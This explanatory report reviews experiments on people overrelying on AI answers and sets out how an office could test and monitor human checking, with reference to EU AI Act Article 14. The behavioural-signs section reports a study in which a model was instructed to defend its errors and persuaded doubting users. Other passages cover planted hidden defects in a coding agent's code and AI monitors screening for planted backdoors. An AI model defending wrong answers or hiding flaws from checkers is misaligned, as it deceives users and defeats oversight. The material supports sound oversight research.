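The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong, so following its advice couldn't count as sensible use of a reliable tool. People could ask for the advice in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last (Study 4). People in some groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

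| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
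| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had asked for the advice. They also gave fewer correct answers, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own.

Financial incentives helped only partly. They led people to ask for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3, and they increased the number of correct answers from people with AI in all three studies that used them. In Studies 3 and 4, people with AI also declined to answer more often when offered incentives, but still far less often than people without AI. Shaw and Nave's combination of pay and feedback also helped only partly with wrong answers to reasoning puzzles.

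Under these rules, declining every question would have cost nothing. In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake lost an average of 6 cents per question, because they answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

The penalty may have had little effect because people with AI thought they were right. With a reward R and a penalty L, answering has a positive expected return only if the chance of being right is above L / (R + L), which is 50% when R and L are equal. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 without AI. If they took 73.5 as their percentage chance of being right, they would have expected to gain by answering. A penalty five times the reward would raise the threshold to 83%, which might make more of them decline to answer. Marcoccia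 and colleagues did not test larger penalties.

These experiments show that letting people decline to answer is a weak safeguard on its own. A visible button marked "could not verify" might work better than a blank box, but the researchers didn't compare the two. We also don't know how often people would decline if the AI were usually right. Participants answered questions rather than checking finished answers against a source, and the paper mentions no time limit.

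### Warning people about known errors

An office can also warn its staff before they start checking. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this with 93 people, mostly students, who played recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it hadn't recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

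One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A second group read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it. The rest got only basic instructions.

The warning about errors led to more checking. For the first job, people who had read it opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on the records of applicants' chatbot interviews, compared with 15. But their decisions were not significantly better. They chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while the group with basic instructions chose 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. The message about responsibility made no significant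 difference to either checking or decisions.

People who read the warning also rated their decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. A manager who relied on page views and a staff survey would think the warning had improved hiring.

Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, whichever instructions they had read. This doesn't show that the extra checking caused the better choices, since careful people may do both. Every group averaged more than four out of five, so the task may also have been too easy to reveal a benefit.

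A more specific warning tells people where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use a language model for each of 20 exam questions. They then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail.

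The lessons also misled people about some subjects. The table shows how often they correctly predicted the model's failures before and after teaching:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions those descriptions didn't fit. The study also had no group that repeated the questions without being taught, so practice may account for some of the overall improvement.

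Learning to predict a model's failures may not help people make better decisions. Stringham and colleagues took their questions and lessons from an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, which found that the lessons did not make people's answers more accurate when they had the model's help. Someone may know that a model is bad at statistics and still be unable to solve a statistics problem. But a clerk who knows that the model often misreads notice periods can look up the right one if she has the lease.

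This approach works only if the model's errors follow a pattern. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics on which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned to distrust GPT-4o on that topic would have no guidance on almost nine-tenths of its errors, and would have to learn a new list of topics when the model changed.

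### What fits into two minutes

The clerk with two minutes loses a quarter of her time to a 30-second pause, or less if she can read the lease while she waits. Two 44-second checks take almost three-quarters of her time. Working out the leaving date herself could take most of the two minutes, leaving little time to compare her answer with the model's.

Of these measures, only judging first has been tested directly under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien task, it was associated with less overreliance but slower decisions.

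A smaller first judgment might fit better. The software could open clause 14 and ask the clerk to type in the notice period before showing her the model's answer. If she typed ninety days and the model had used sixty, the software could point out the mismatch. She would check only one fact, but the leaving date depends on it. None of these studies tested such a design.

An office with many answers to check could use the slower measures only on the doubtful ones. If a clerk has 40 minutes to check 20 answers, pausing for 30 seconds on each would take ten minutes, but pausing on only four would take two. This helps only if the office can tell which four are doubtful, and uncertainty scores are often a poor guide.

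Teaching beforehand uses none of the two minutes, but it helps only with the kinds of error it covers. A "could not verify" button takes a second to press, but Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that people who have seen a fluent answer will rarely think they need it. The office could instead mark the answer that way automatically when time runs out and pass it to a colleague. The tenant would wait longer, but an unfinished check would no longer count as approval.

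## Choosing and testing an oversight interface

Published experiments can narrow a team's choice of interface, but they can't settle it. Checkers, documents and errors differ from one workplace to another, and most of the experiments had no time limit. The housing office would need a test of its own, which it could run in seven steps:

1. Estimate the share correct. Someone with plenty of time checks a random sample of past answers against the leases and keeps every error found.
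2. Compare the costs of the two mistakes. A false rejection might cost ten minutes of a colleague's time, while a missed error might cost a tenant a month's rent.
3. Fix the time available, and decide what happens to answers that nobody reaches.
4. Choose two or three candidate cues, and add a version with only the answer and the lease for comparison.
5. Plant seeded errors that resemble the real ones from step 1.
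6. Assign checkers to the versions at random, and give everyone the same answers and the real time limit.
7. Compare detection rates, false rejection rates and times.

A sample of 200 answers is a reasonable start for step 1. If 10% of them are wrong, the estimate's margin of error is about four percentage points, and the team has 20 real errors to copy. The team can then use the share of correct answers and the two costs to repeat the earlier break-even calculation for grounding highlights.

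Questionnaires can show whether people will put up with an interface, but they shouldn't be the basis for choosing one. In the CSIRO experiment, Irons and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). The group with explanations reported a lighter workload than the group with full documents, but missed the most errors.

### One hour and 100 answers

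Suppose that the office has one hour to check 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. It is choosing between the three kinds of supporting text in the CSIRO experiment. For each one,

answers checked = 3,600 / seconds per answer, up to 100

errors caught = answers checked × 0.10 × detection rate

false rejections = answers checked × 0.90 × false rejection rate

The times from that experiment, and the detection and false rejection rates derived from it, give:

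| | Full document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Time used | 60 minutes | 55 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Errors caught | 5.8 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Errors not caught | 4.2 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 14 | 2 |

These figures come from a study without a time limit, so they only illustrate the method. The times cover only correct judgments. In the study, 30% of the answers were wrong, not 10%, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

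When checkers get full documents, about half of the errors they miss are in the 21 answers they never reach. If the office holds those answers back, only about two errors reach tenants, about as many as when checkers get passages, but 21 tenants have to wait. So how the office handles unchecked answers can matter as much as which cue it uses.

The best choice also depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false rejection. If the office sends unchecked answers, explanations are best when a missed error is less than about 2.7 times as bad, full documents are best between about 2.7 and 3.5 times, and passages are best above that. Here a missed error can cost a month's rent and a false rejection takes ten minutes of staff time, so passages are clearly best.

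Checking with explanations leaves 18 minutes unused. In that time, staff could check about 23 of the accepted answers, picked at random, against the full documents. This would catch about one more error, for a total of five, compared with eight caught with passages.

### How many judgments a test needs

An office that tries two interfaces on a handful of errors will learn very little. Suppose that the true detection rates are 55% and 72%, about the same as with and without grounding highlights. The number of judgments of wrong answers needed in each group is

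n = [1.96 √(2d(1 − d)) + 0.84 √(d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂))]² / (d₁ − d₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the two detection rates and d is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of finding this difference if it is real. With these rates the top of the fraction is about 3.60 and the bottom is 0.0289, so n is about 125. To tell 65% from 72%, each group would need about 690.

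False rejections need a separate sample-size calculation. Distinguishing a false rejection rate of 9% from one of 16%, roughly the gap between full documents and passages, takes about 350 judgments of correct answers per group.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, as if each came from a different person. Several judgments from one careful person tend to be right together, so they carry less information. If each person judges m wrong answers, the team should multiply n by

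1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between one person's judgments. The spread of scores in the CSIRO experiment suggests, very roughly, that r is around 0.1. With five wrong answers each, the 125 judgments become 175, or 35 people per group. Asking fewer people to judge more answers is a poor substitute. Eight clerks who each judged 22 wrong answers would give 176 judgments, worth only about 57 independent ones. A small office could have each clerk use both interfaces, in random order and on different answers, so that it compares people with themselves.

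The test also needs many different errors, because some are much harder to catch than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, on six short Python tasks. The paper mentions no time limit. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. People fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If a test uses only two or three errors, its result could easily depend more on how hard those errors are to catch than on the cue.

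### Making seeded errors realistic

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. Irons and colleagues edited their planted errors to match the right answers in format and detail, which removed superficial clues, but many still had no basis in the article. One changed a study's location from Scotland to Alberta, and another replaced camera traps with drones. A model that misreads a lease may instead give a real number from the wrong clause. A hurried clerk could find that number in the document and take it as confirmation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors don't fully capture natural ones and that there is no established way to imitate them. Reusing real errors from past answers avoids much of this problem.

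Airports have long used seeded errors to test security officers. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' luggage and record whether the officer notices. Officers in the EU who miss too many have to retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images from their own airport. They judged that 34% either had visible flaws, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons in bags.

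Officers at that airport detected 88% of the projected weapons. If they recognised some as fakes, their detection rate for real weapons could be lower. An office can check for the same problem by mixing its seeded errors with real ones and asking experienced staff which are which. If staff do better than chance, the seeded errors need to be more realistic.

A test in which half of the answers are wrong will probably overstate the share of errors that people would catch in an office where 5% are wrong. The evidence comes from searching pictures, which differs from reading answers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search pictures for a target. As targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%, mainly because people become more reluctant to report one. *Comparing Breast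 Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

A realistic error rate makes the test much longer. To get 125 judgments of wrong answers, a group needs to judge 250 answers if half are wrong and 2,500 if 5% are. A team could compare cues at a high error rate, then measure how often people using the best cue catch rare seeded errors during ordinary work.

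Even then, seeding errors changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with no time limit. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with a known T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms hardly increased, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets did increase them.

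This is useful if the office keeps planting errors, but the detection rate measured with planted errors may not last once the office stops planting them. The benefit in Becker and colleagues' later experiments also depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. If all the planted errors are wrong dates, clerks may get better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing a missing clause.

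Many offices also have software that screens answers before a person sees them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure both stages together, as the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that neither the AI monitors nor the staff identify. Suppose that the software flags 60% of wrong answers, and that clerks catch 70% of the flagged ones and 20% of the rest. The office then catches 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. A test with only flagged answers would have shown 70%. In any test, the software has to remove every seeded error before an answer reaches a tenant.

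### Dividing time between marked and unmarked text

If the interface has uncertainty highlights, the team also has to decide how much time to spend on text without them. A simple guide is to compare

chance that the claim is wrong × chance of catching the error / time per check

for marked and unmarked claims. With the figures given earlier for SpanUQ, which scores claims from a model's internal activity, 51% of marked claims and 10.5% of unmarked ones are wrong. A marked claim is therefore the better use of time unless it takes about five times as long to check. With marks based on token probabilities, the figures are 32% and 15%, and the advantage disappears if marked claims take just over twice as long. Costs belong in the comparison too, because an unmarked notice period matters more to the tenant than a marked street name.

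For example, suppose a batch contains 100 claims, SpanUQ marks 20 of them, and the clerk has time to check 40. If she judges each claim correctly, she would catch about 12 errors by checking the 20 marked claims and 20 random unmarked ones, compared with about seven by checking 40 claims at random.

With time for only 20 checks, she would catch the most errors, about ten, by checking only marked claims. If she replaced four of those with random unmarked claims, she would catch between one and two fewer errors per batch, but without those four checks the office could not estimate how many errors go unmarked.

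This sample is necessary even if the marking software has a good published score. Zhang and colleagues report that SpanUQ has an AUROC between 0.908 and 0.944. AUROC is the chance that a claim labelled uncertain gets a higher doubt score than one labelled certain, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the labels come from disagreement between repeated answers, so they miss any mistake that the model makes every time.

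The sample has to be random because clerks choosing for themselves will pick claims that look odd, and the errors that matter here look fine. Software can select the sample and show random and doubtful claims in the same way, so that nobody takes the random ones less seriously. Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If 60 unmarked claims contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%. Estimating a rate near 10% to within five percentage points takes about 145 claims, or 29 batches at five claims per batch.

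### Watching the acceptance rate

Once the interface is in use, the acceptance rate is the easiest warning sign to track, because every decision counts toward it. It exceeds the share of answers that are correct only if missed errors outnumber false rejections, as happened when people saw explanations in the CSIRO experiment.

People can still miss many errors when their acceptance rate is below the share of answers that are correct. In the one-hour example, 90% of the answers are correct and people with passages would accept about 78%. If they caught only 40% of errors instead of 81%, they would still accept only 82% of answers. The office should therefore also compare the acceptance rate with the rate it measured for the same interface during the test.

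If staff check 500 answers a week and accept 90% on average, the weekly acceptance rate will usually vary between about 87% and 93% by chance. A lasting rise could mean staff have become less careful or the model has improved. Seeded errors help distinguish the two. If staff still catch as many of them as before, the model has probably improved, and a new audit of random answers can confirm it. The office should repeat that audit whenever the model changes.

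### Behavioural signs of overreliance

An interface could also watch how people work and step in when they seem to be accepting too much. Liu and colleagues looked for such signs in their 15-minute tasks. A browser extension recorded scrolling, clicks, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. Software cut these records into pieces of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Of 154 groups, 54 passed tests of consistency on new data, and 18 of these were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. The researchers described five patterns:

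| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, in trip planning | Five or six copies a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting, in trip planning and summarising | – | Reading the task page before using the model |
| Consulting the answer, in ranking items | Going back to it for each item | Reading it, then ranking several items in a row |
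| Editing, in summarising | Fast scrolling and one long paste | Small changes to particular passages |
| Pausing, in ranking items | A long pause, then a follow-up question to the model | – |

The people who paused had often noticed something wrong, but they took their doubts back to the model, which had instructions to defend its errors. One asked it, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant wrote that the model "convinced" them.

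These patterns are worth testing but aren't yet reliable enough to trigger warnings. Some are based on very few people (nine for the pauses). The pieces of each record also overlapped heavily and shared the same overreliance score, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pieces would. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model, and that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour. They propose responses such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text, or splitting a long paste into parts to check one by one, but didn't test these responses.

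Pauses had the opposite meaning in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study. When people fixed the hidden defect in a task, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading the code during these pauses. Typing speed and mouse movement made no difference. People also spent longer on tasks when they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

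Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. On the tasks where people missed the defect, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Their thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings worked best for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people use such scales differently. When a clerk reports checking less thoroughly than usual, it may be a useful warning that they missed an error.

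A visible error made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the automatic checks had failed. When a correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, an occasional seeded error with feedback won't keep people careful for a whole afternoon.

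### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), the people assigned to oversight must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Paragraph 4 also requires that they be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

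These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed rules include the requirements for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

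The stand-alone category covers listed uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Software that helps decide who qualifies for housing support might fall into it, but a tool that only answers questions about a lease probably would not. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, and the final ones are due by August 2027.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't say how to test for automation bias. Making people aware of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. The mock recruiters described earlier checked more when they were warned about errors, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can choose whether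 to show passages or explanations, but the employer using the system decides whether a clerk has two minutes or ten to check an answer.
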